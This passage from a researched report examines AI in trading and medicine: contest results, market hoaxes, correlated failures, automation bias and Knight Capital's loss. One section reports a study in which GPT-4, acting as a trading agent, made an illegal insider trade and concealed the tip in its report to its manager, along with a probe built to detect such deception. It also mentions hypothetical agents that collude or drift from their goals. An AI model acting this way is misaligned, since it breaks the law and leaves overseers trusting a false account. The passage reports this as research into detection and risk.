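| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | 6 | 17 days | Qwen3 Max, +22% | GPT-5, about −60% |
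| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | 8 | 2 weeks | Grok 4.20, +12% on average | Not reported |
| University of Hong Kong, currencies | 10 | 6 weeks | Qwen, +9.9% | DeepSeek, −15.1% |

Contests this short are weak evidence of which model is best. A trader with an exceptional Sharpe ratio of 2 would still have about a 35% chance of losing money in any two weeks. DeepSeek came second in the cryptocurrency contest and last in currencies, while GPT-5 came last in cryptocurrencies and its successor, GPT-5.1, came second in technology shares. Qwen finished first in two live contests and in the Tsinghua test, but Nof1's founder told Bloomberg that Qwen readily used high leverage, meaning it traded with a lot of borrowed money. Leverage makes very good and very bad results more likely, whether or not a trader has skill.

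The losses are more informative than the rankings because they were so common. One likely cause is excessive trading. In one of the technology-share contests, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade cost 0.02% of the account, trading would cost Grok about 3% of its account and Qwen about 28%. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* found that models that traded more, or took more risk, didn't necessarily earn more. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which covered US shares and prediction markets, models that users rated highly as chatbots were not necessarily better traders.

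Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, provide the strongest live evidence in favour of language models. From April 2025, they had a model search the web every night and score each of about 1,000 large US companies from −5 to 5. Buying the 20 highest-scoring shares at each market opening and replacing them the next morning would have gained about 50% by January 2026, compared with 26% for the index of all these companies. The Sharpe ratio was 2.43, and trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of the extra profit because large companies' shares are cheap to trade.

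Chen and Pu fixed every score before the market opened, so the model can't have remembered the outcomes, but this result might still be luck. The test lasted nine months in a strongly rising market, and the advantage faded quickly when the portfolio included more than the top few companies. The model also couldn't identify shares that would do badly, whereas GPT-4's headline scores had worked best for bad news. Chen and Pu suggest that companies obscure their bad news, which makes it harder to recognise from a web search. The difference shows that skill at judging headlines isn't the same as general skill at judging companies.

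Better tools might also improve contest results. Jim Moran, who tracks such contests, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a hedge fund with private research and faster trading. On his blog, Moran reported that at least one model made money in each of 11 contests, but the typical model made a profit in only two. A firm that found a profitable agent would have good reason to keep it secret, so public results may understate what the best systems can do.

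### False news that moved prices

Models that trade on text and images depend on what people publish, and some of it is false. Three well-known cases affected the whole US stock market:

| Date | False report | Effect on the S&P 500 | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2013 | Hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House | Fell about 0.9%, or $136 billion, and recovered within about six minutes | None in writing the post; programs that scan news may have sold on it |
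| 22 May 2023 | A picture on Twitter showed an explosion near the Pentagon | Fell about 0.3% and recovered within about ten minutes | AI probably generated the picture |
| 7 April 2025 | Posts on X said the US was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs | Added roughly $2.4 trillion in about ten minutes, most of which disappeared within half an hour | None known in creating the report |

The only case with an AI-generated fake had the smallest effect. The picture showed a dramatic event in a busy place, so local officials could quickly deny it. The tariff report involved no invented picture, but it was much more believable because a White House adviser had that morning given a vague answer to a question about a pause, investors were desperate for good news, and the television channel CNBC and the news agency Reuters repeated the claim. Two days later the government did announce a 90-day pause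 for most countries, and the index rose 9.5%.

These cases suggest that a fake's effect depends less on how realistic it looks than on whether investors already find the story plausible and whether trusted outlets repeat it. AI could still make such fakes more dangerous, because one person can now produce a photograph, a video and an official-looking statement that support one another. A trader who checks a headline by looking for a second source may then find another part of the same fake.

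Most shareholders lost nothing in these episodes, because prices soon recovered. The people who lost money had sold near the bottom in 2013 and 2023, or bought near the top in 2025. A single company may be more exposed than the whole market because fewer people can correct a false report about it. In 2000, long before generative AI, a fake press release cut the share price of the technology company Emulex by about 60% before the exchange halted trading.

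A language model that scores headlines can make this worse if nobody asks it to check them. Lopez-Lira and Tang prompted their model to judge whether news was good or bad for a company, not whether it was true. Their strategy would mostly have avoided these three hoaxes anyway, because it trades at the next market opening or, for news during the day, at least 15 minutes later. They also found no significant profit from trading between one minute and 15 minutes after a headline appeared. A firm that relies on the slower drift could therefore wait for a denial without losing much profit. Firms that compete to trade within the first second can't wait, and many investors following one model could amplify the first move.

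### Insider trading in a simulation

A trading agent can also receive information that is true but illegal to trade on. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested this in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023) by making GPT-4 the trading agent of an invented firm. The agent's manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results soon, and the agent looked for ordinary trades without success. Then a colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

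GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. When it explained the trade to its manager, it left out the tip about 90% of the time and usually gave ordinary market analysis as the reason. It made the illegal trade much less often when the researchers removed the pressure or strictly prohibited insider trading, but the prohibition didn't stop it entirely.

The researchers designed the scenario to tempt the model, so the three-quarters figure isn't an estimate of how often a real trading agent would break the law. A bank could also block trades in any company on a restricted list, whatever reasons the agent gave. But the bank wouldn't know to list a company because of a merger it hadn't heard about, and in the experiment the agent's explanation would have misled anyone who relied on it.

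In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran the same scenario with a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, which also concealed insider trading. They trained a simple detector to recognise deception from the model's internal activity. In tests that included this scenario, the detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations. A similar error rate would produce about 100 false alarms a day at a firm whose agents write 10,000 honest messages daily. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a bank usually doesn't have when it rents a commercial model.

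No rerun on the leading models of 2026 appears to have been published. A rerun would also have a problem similar to look-ahead bias. The scenario has been online since 2023, so a new model's training text probably includes descriptions of it and of the response researchers hoped to see. If a model didn't act on the tip, that might be because it was trained on those descriptions, and checking this would require a scenario that nobody has published.

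## Could one fault hit many hospitals or trading firms at once?

Suppose 100 trading firms each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure on any given day. On average one firm fails per day, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more firms fail on the same day is about 1 in 13 million, or once in 36,000 years. If every failure comes from one shared fault, all 100 firms fail together about once every 100 days.

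Real firms are somewhere in between. Suppose 90% of each firm's failures come from its own mistakes and the rest from a fault in software that all the firms use. The shared fault then occurs on about one day in 1,000, so all the firms fail together roughly once every three years. A firm could not easily see this danger in its own records, because 90% of its failures involve no other firm.

### When orders point the same way

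Working programs can also cause trouble together if they all buy or sell at once. When traders decide independently, one trader's purchases partly cancel another's sales. Let n be the number of traders, σ the typical swing in one trader's orders, and ρ the correlation between any two traders, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their combined orders, which is the square of the typical swing, is:

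nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The first term on the left comes from the traders individually and the second from pairs of traders. With 100 traders there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so even a weak correlation adds up. If each trader's orders typically swing by 1,000 shares, the totals are:

| Correlation between traders | Typical swing in total orders | Compared with independent traders |
|---|---|---|
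| 0 | 10,000 shares | 1 time |
| 0.01 | 14,100 shares | 1.4 times |
| 0.2 | 45,600 shares | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 100,000 shares | 10 times |

At a correlation of 0.2, one trader's orders account for only 4% of the variation in another's, so someone comparing the two would hardly notice the resemblance. But however many traders there are, their combined orders still swing at least about 45% as much as they would if all of them traded identically.

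Similar orders aren't always harmful. If a drug fails its final trial, most of the company's shareholders have good reason to sell, and the price should fall. The danger is greater when the orders are based on the same mistake, or when the sales trigger more sales.

### How selling causes more selling

Many investors sell when prices fall, because their lenders demand more collateral or because a fund reaches its loss limit. Suppose every 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by a further k%. An initial fall of 2% then grows to 2/(1 − k)%, which is 4% if k is 0.5 and 10% if k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading. When more trading programs sell on the same signal, k rises.

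The best-known example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the two US market regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a mutual fund was using a fixed-rule program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index. Each minute the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with spoofing that day, so the program was probably not the only cause.

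This crash did not require machine learning. A program trained with RL might have done better, since a reward based on the sale price would have favoured slower selling. But the high-frequency firms' behaviour shows how programs that each limit their own risk can leave a market with few buyers who hold what they buy.

Fixed rules still have this effect. The Bank of England committee that watches for threats to Britain's financial system pointed to recent falls in South Korean shares, which leveraged funds had amplified (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, November 2026). A fund that promises twice the market's daily return holds $200 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money. If the market falls 10%, the fund loses $20, leaving $80 of investors' money and $180 of shares. It must then sell $20 of shares to get back to twice $80. Every fund with the same promise has to sell on the same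 afternoon. These funds are a baseline for judging AI because they show how much correlated selling markets already produce without it.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Economists at the US Federal Reserve tested this with AI traders by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run on humans and published in 2009. Participants trade one after another. Each gets a private hint about whether an asset is valuable, sees the earlier trades, and then buys or sells at a price set by a market maker, or does nothing. The economists used 32 AI traders, each representing the average response of four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

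The experiment has two versions because following the crowd is sometimes sensible. Suppose an asset is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability, and hints are right 70% of the time. Two traders have bought, and a third receives a bad hint. Informed traders know that earlier trades have a 95% chance of coming from someone with a hint. Taking everything into account, the third trader should value the asset at about $68. What the trader should do depends on the price:

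| What the market maker believes about each earlier trade | Price after two purchases | Best choice for the third trader |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance that the trader had a hint | About $83 | Sell, following the bad hint |
| 14% chance that the trader had a hint | About $56 | Buy, following the crowd |

The language models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational choices than the human traders had. But if the economists explicitly told them to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. A trading firm would probably give that instruction, so the models may be less independent in use than they were in the basic test.

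The experiment also gave traders different hints, which made them more likely to disagree. In a real market, 50 funds might send the same headline to the same model. They could then all place the same order, even if the model ignored what other traders were doing. This would be herding without imitation, so the Fed result doesn't contradict warnings about firms that share a model.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, with language models as investors in a simulated mutual fund. Each investor had to decide whether to sell its shares back to the fund, a choice that can depend on both the economy and what other investors will do. The Q-learning investors all withdrew even when economic conditions were strong and gave them no reason to. The language models never withdrew under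 strong conditions, but under intermediate conditions they coordinated poorly and their withdrawals were hard to predict.

Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning result, a run on a healthy fund, to the "hot stove effect", a lasting reaction to bad results. The same effect made the trading programs in Dou and colleagues' experiments too cautious, which reduced competition between speculators. Better learning methods might remove it, as they did in some of the collusion experiments, so the result is better evidence of a risk from this simple algorithm than from RL in general.

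Live contests provide weak evidence that language models from different suppliers do not closely imitate each other. In the cryptocurrency contest described earlier, the models' results differed too much for them all to have taken the same positions. But those models traded small sums in ordinary conditions, and they might behave more alike in a crisis.

*Project Logos* (2026) is a more direct test, now under way. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. BIS plans to compare the models with fixed-rule programs, find out what makes them act alike, and see whether they amplify shocks. No results appear to have come out yet. They will be most useful if the researchers vary the model, the instructions and the news separately,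 because each possible cause of similar behaviour would need a different remedy. For example, using several suppliers would help if the model causes the similarity, but not if every firm gives its model the same loss limit.

### What central bankers have warned about

The fullest argument that AI trading could become correlated is still *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee. Hall (2024) imagined a neural network called Val that trades on the difference between an asset's price and its true value. If Val beats human traders, investors move their money to it and the human traders leave the market. Firms then settle on the best way to build such a system and have little reason to pay for alternatives. Limited ability to process information weakens each human trader but gives the market a variety of opinions, and Hall expected much of that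 variety to disappear.

One objection is that crowded strategies earn less, which gives firms a reason to try something else. The falling profits from trading on headlines fit this objection. Hall answered that funds may instead borrow more to keep their returns up. A fund with $5 of holdings for each $1 of its own money loses half that money if the holdings fall 10%. With $10 of holdings for each $1, it loses everything. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that nearly collapsed in 1998, before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue.

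Hall presented this as a thought experiment, not as a description of the market in 2024, and thought that AI might increase variety at first. A second imagined program, Flo, studied other traders instead of true value. It might learn that it profits from unstable markets and start to make them less stable, or learn to collude. Simulations of collusion and price manipulation give some support to Hall's case for Flo, but the case for Val depends mainly on the assumption that firms will converge on one design. Language models have had weak results at choosing shares, so firms have little to converge on yet.

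In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though herding was a possible danger (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). But in April 2026 the Bank predicted in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that risks would probably increase, "potentially rapidly", because financial firms intended to use more advanced AI. The Bank also rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

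In the June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that agents could amplify market swings if they reacted the same way to the same prompts or events, especially if their goals drifted from the ones people had set. Breeden suggested exploring whether agents' goals could include the public interest as well as profit. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (the supply of willing buyers and sellers).

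These later warnings don't report that AI agents have caused a market crisis. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. Since Hall's 2025 statement, the changes have mainly been in what agents can do and how much firms plan to use them. Those changes justify preparation, but they don't show how likely a crisis is.

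The committee also warned about AI agents that move people's savings. An agent that moves its owner's money at the first hint of trouble could be working as intended, yet help to bring down a sound bank if millions of agents did the same. This could happen faster than any run by human customers. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day without AI agents. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* describes a November speech in which Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised the same concern. The risk is small while banks such as JPMorgan keep outside agents from moving money, but banks' own automatic savings tools could have a similar effect if they all used the same warning signs.

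Financial professionals' concern about AI is a poor measure of the risk that one fault could hit many firms at once. In a Fed survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, but CNA reports that their worries included cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' shares. Such a fall would hurt investors even if no AI system placed trades.

### Many firms, few suppliers

Firms that trade in quite different ways may still depend on the same computers or models. The British surveys suggest that this dependence is growing:

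| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers: share held by the top three | 73% | 79% |
| AI model providers: share held by the top three | 44% | 54% |
| AI systems that come from third parties | About 33% | 39% |

The 2024 figures come from the Bank of England and the 2026 figures from Lewis Silkin. The provider figures are shares of the relationships that firms reported, so a bank that runs its whole business on one cloud can count the same as one that uses it for a trial. The 2026 figure for models also covers only those that firms reach over the internet, and the set of firms surveyed changed, so the increases are less certain than the high level of concentration. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material in 2026, so firms depend on them for more than office tools.

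A global survey by Cambridge Judge Business School found a similar pattern, with 76% of financial firms using OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Seers (2026) notes in *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* that firms answered between October 2025 and January 2026, so the ranking may have changed. The percentages add up to well over 100, so many firms already use more than one supplier.

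A second supplier is useful only if the firm can switch to it in time. Lewis Silkin reports that firms considered many of their cloud services both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. Two model companies may also rent computers from the same cloud provider, so one outage could stop both. According to *Bank of England*, a report in the German newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, an expert panel at the Bank of England expects AI use to spread faster than firms' ability to replace a supplier. The panel includes employees of Amazon and Microsoft, so this concern doesn't come only from the companies' critics.

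Shared suppliers can still reduce total disruption. Suppose 100 firms each run their own computers and lose 20 hours a year to breakdowns. If they all move to a cloud provider that fails for five hours a year, the total falls from 2,000 hours to 500. But all the firms lose the same five hours, so customers can't turn to a competitor. If the outage came during a sharp fall in prices, many market makers might go offline just when sellers needed them.

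Firms may also have trouble noticing a fault before it spreads. In the British survey, 77% relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside. A supplier's update to its model could change the behaviour of thousands of customers' systems overnight, with each customer trusting that the supplier had checked the update. This dependence on suppliers is the biggest difference between language models and older trading software, which firms more often wrote or at least configured themselves.

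### Attacks on shared software

An outage is usually an accident, but an attacker can choose when to strike and look for the weakness that affects the most victims. Many firms use the same operating systems, security programs and free software components, so one flaw can expose them all to attack. AI models that find such flaws help both attackers and defenders. The Bank of England committee judged that increasingly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, would let attackers find and use shared weaknesses faster, and warned of "correlated disruption" across the financial system.

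Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they then have to repair them everywhere. Breeden pointed out that attackers can study a published repair to work out the flaw it fixes, and then attack organisations that haven't installed it. A firm that waits a week to test an update is therefore exposed for that week. Installing updates immediately is also risky, because a faulty one can disrupt many firms at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world.

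The Bank of England committee cited outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how problems at one provider can affect many firms at once, although it did not attribute either outage to AI. Börsen-Zeitung reports that an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions interrupted benefit payments and that financial firms have been strengthening their systems since. In the British survey, 80% of firms expected advanced AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

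Some attacks will succeed, so much depends on how fast firms recover. Breeden asked whether large institutions need a completely separate backup system, or the ability to rebuild their main systems from bare machines. Another option is to let one bank take over another's basic services, as Ukraine's banks prepared to do in 2022. A backup helps only if it doesn't share the main system's flaw. In the CrowdStrike incident, a second data centre running the same software would have crashed with the first.

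That incident also hit hospitals. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet-connected services of 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruptions at 759 (34%). Some of the affected services, such as patient records, were important to care. The scans couldn't show whether patients were harmed. But a hospital that loses its systems normally sends some patients elsewhere, which works badly when neighbouring hospitals have the same problem.

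### The same model in hundreds of hospitals

A shared model can do harm without any outage or attack. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, built a program into its software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. The program is older than today's language models and didn't choose treatments. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before outside researchers published much evidence on how well it worked.

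*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic reported.

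Doctors could recognise sepsis without the program, so they didn't necessarily miss the cases it missed. The model added little, flagging only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics, about 7% of all cases. The more likely harms were time wasted on false alarms and false reassurance from a low score.

Lyons and colleagues (2023) examined the model at nine hospitals in one US network, where the comparable score ranged from about 55%, close to guessing, to 73%. Because the model's accuracy depends on the patients, some hospitals that use it may not have a problem that others do.

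Failures can still happen at many hospitals at once when a change affects patients everywhere. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) tracked the Epic model's alerts at 24 hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. As the first wave arrived, the number of patients in these hospitals fell 35%, but daily alerts rose 43%. The share of patients setting off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Many of them were seriously ill with COVID-19, so the alerts weren't necessarily wrong. But staff at all these hospitals had to deal with more alerts during a crisis, from a model that had learned from patients who never had the disease.

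Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, which should make faults vary more between hospitals. But many hospitals still depend on the same few suppliers. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health records. Only 61% of the hospitals using models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients. There seem to be no equivalent figures for how many hospitals rely on the same language model, but a health-record company could add one to all its customers' systems in a single update.

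Hospitals might protect themselves by having a second model check the first. Suppose each model misses 10% of cancers. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of cancers. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second model catches only 45% of the first one's misses instead of 90%. Models from rival companies may have learned from much the same public images and text, so a hospital should measure how often both models miss the same cancers in its own cases before it counts the second as a safeguard.

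One large advantage of sharing a model is that its faults can be easier to find. In the earlier example of a sepsis unit with 200 patients a year, a bad dosing policy caused four extra deaths, too few for the unit to notice. If 500 such units used the same policy, there would be about 2,000 extra deaths among 100,000 patients, while chance alone typically moves the total by only about 130. Anyone who pooled the records and knew which version of the policy each unit was using would see the pattern clearly, but each hospital could miss it in its own records.

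## Can doctors and traders still supervise these systems?

Pooled records can expose a faulty system only after it has harmed people. To catch mistakes sooner, many hospitals and trading firms keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a system's output before it takes effect. That person needs enough time to check the output, information to check it against, the skill to recognise a mistake, the authority to overrule the system and a safe way to stop it. The check can fail if any of these is lacking. For example, a trader may see at once that a program is going wrong but have to find a manager before switching it off.

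### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, affects even very experienced doctors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the other 40, they made 12 wrong.

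| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Programs in clinical use are wrong far less often than the suggestions in this experiment were, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often they do in practice.

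A program can also mislead doctors when it marks nothing. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. For cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The set included 14 such misses, a far higher share than a screening clinic would see. In the Swedish screening trial, sensitivity rose with AI, so any such effect there was smaller than the benefit.

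Doctors who agree with a program's wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, because a hard case can mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors saw its live suggestions in only some of them. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made the same mistake 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%, though some of the researchers work for its maker.

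Training doesn't reliably protect doctors from AI errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions in three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model and that the group given the errors reasoned significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the course was useless.

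A warning may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general test accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different models, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, so the three rating models probably didn't share them. The traffic light would be less useful against a mistake that all the models make.

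Under less artificial conditions, the harm seems smaller than the benefit. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that automation bias occurred at a rate of about 7%, while AI improved performance overall. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it made participants rely more heavily on wrong output. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each examined 658 cases with and without AI. They were right 91.7% of the time with it and 83.2% without it. They also agreed with one another more often with AI, partly because they were more accurate. But a colleague who uses the same program also gives a less independent second opinion.

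People tend to avoid the effort of checking AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work. Doctors also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition that can lead to cancer of the oesophagus, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Simply telling doctors to distrust AI could therefore also do harm.

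Doctors can fail to learn from experience that an AI system is unreliable, as Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups: 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated it as more effective in the first group.

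Physicians who followed the labels saw little evidence that the labels were wrong. The average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. A real doctor would know more about each patient, but would also wait longer for results and see fewer similar cases.

### Does reliance on AI erode skill?

A supervisor has to be able to do the work without the system, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) treats this expertise as a precondition for meaningful oversight. The best-known evidence that doctors may lose it comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to spot bowel growths. The date then determined whether the software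 was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after it (22.4%). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

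This before-and-after comparison suggests a loss of skill but can't prove one, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the researchers didn't record. Busier endoscopists may also have spent less time on each examination, but the study had no data on that.

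The results with the software switched on give these explanations some support. Endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier, although chance could explain the difference. Such software usually raises detection in trials, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may instead have exaggerated the benefit because doctors in them had become worse at working without AI.

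Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill these doctors had practised for almost 28 years on average. They may just have paid less attention when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse. They also found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. Other evidence suggests the opposite of deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". A trial that randomly assigned endoscopists to periods with and without AI, and then tested them without it, would give a much clearer answer. In the meantime, a hospital could schedule regular days without AI and track each doctor's detection rate.

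### A better system with less alert reviewers

Reviewers may become less alert because a system improves. In an invented example, a hospital's program errs in 20 of every 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, so they miss 8. A better version errs in only 5 of every 1,000 cases, but reviewers catch just 30% of its errors because they rarely see one. If the hospital then uses the better version for four times as many cases, reviewers miss 14 errors for every 8 they missed before.

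| Program | Cases | Errors | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Better version | 1,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Better version, wider use | 4,000 | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The risk in each case has fallen by more than half, but the program's total harm has risen by 75%, if every error does equal damage. If the reviewers had kept catching 60% of errors, the number they missed would have stayed at 8. Using the program more widely still prevents harm if doctors previously handled the extra 3,000 cases and let through more than 3.5 errors per 1,000.

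A hospital can't easily see this happening, because its records don't show the errors that nobody caught. It can test reviewers by planting known errors among the cases, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers catch 15 of 50, they probably miss most real errors of the same kind. The hospital must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone's treatment. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override a system and how well they perform without it, though researchers still need to test whether these measures predict safety.

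### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Traders often have far less time than doctors. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of a fixed-rule program for about 45 minutes, and the loss of more than $460 million nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to exchanges when a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that had once switched it on. When customers' orders reached the server, the old function repeatedly sent them out, because an earlier change had removed its check for whether an order was complete.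 It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's staff had the information to prevent this but didn't recognise it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, managers saw on a monitoring screen that a huge position was building up, but the screen didn't display the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the program.

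No one could have approved the trades individually. At ten seconds each, checking 4 million trades would take one person about 460 days without a break.

### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

Pre-trade limits automatically check orders before they leave the firm. They can block an order that is too large, has an unusual price, repeats an earlier one or would take the firm's total position past a set amount. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Its unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. An automatic check could have stopped the program early, even if no one understood the fault.

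The check should run outside the trading program, so that one fault can't disable both. Even then, it can't detect a bad strategy that stays within the limits. For example, a program that has learned to trade too cautiously against its rivals would pass every check on the size of its orders.

A kill switch cancels a program's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. A person can operate it, or software can trigger it when losses reach a certain amount. It can stop behaviour that nobody set a limit for, but a person operating it has to notice the problem in time. It also leaves the firm holding whatever the program has already bought.

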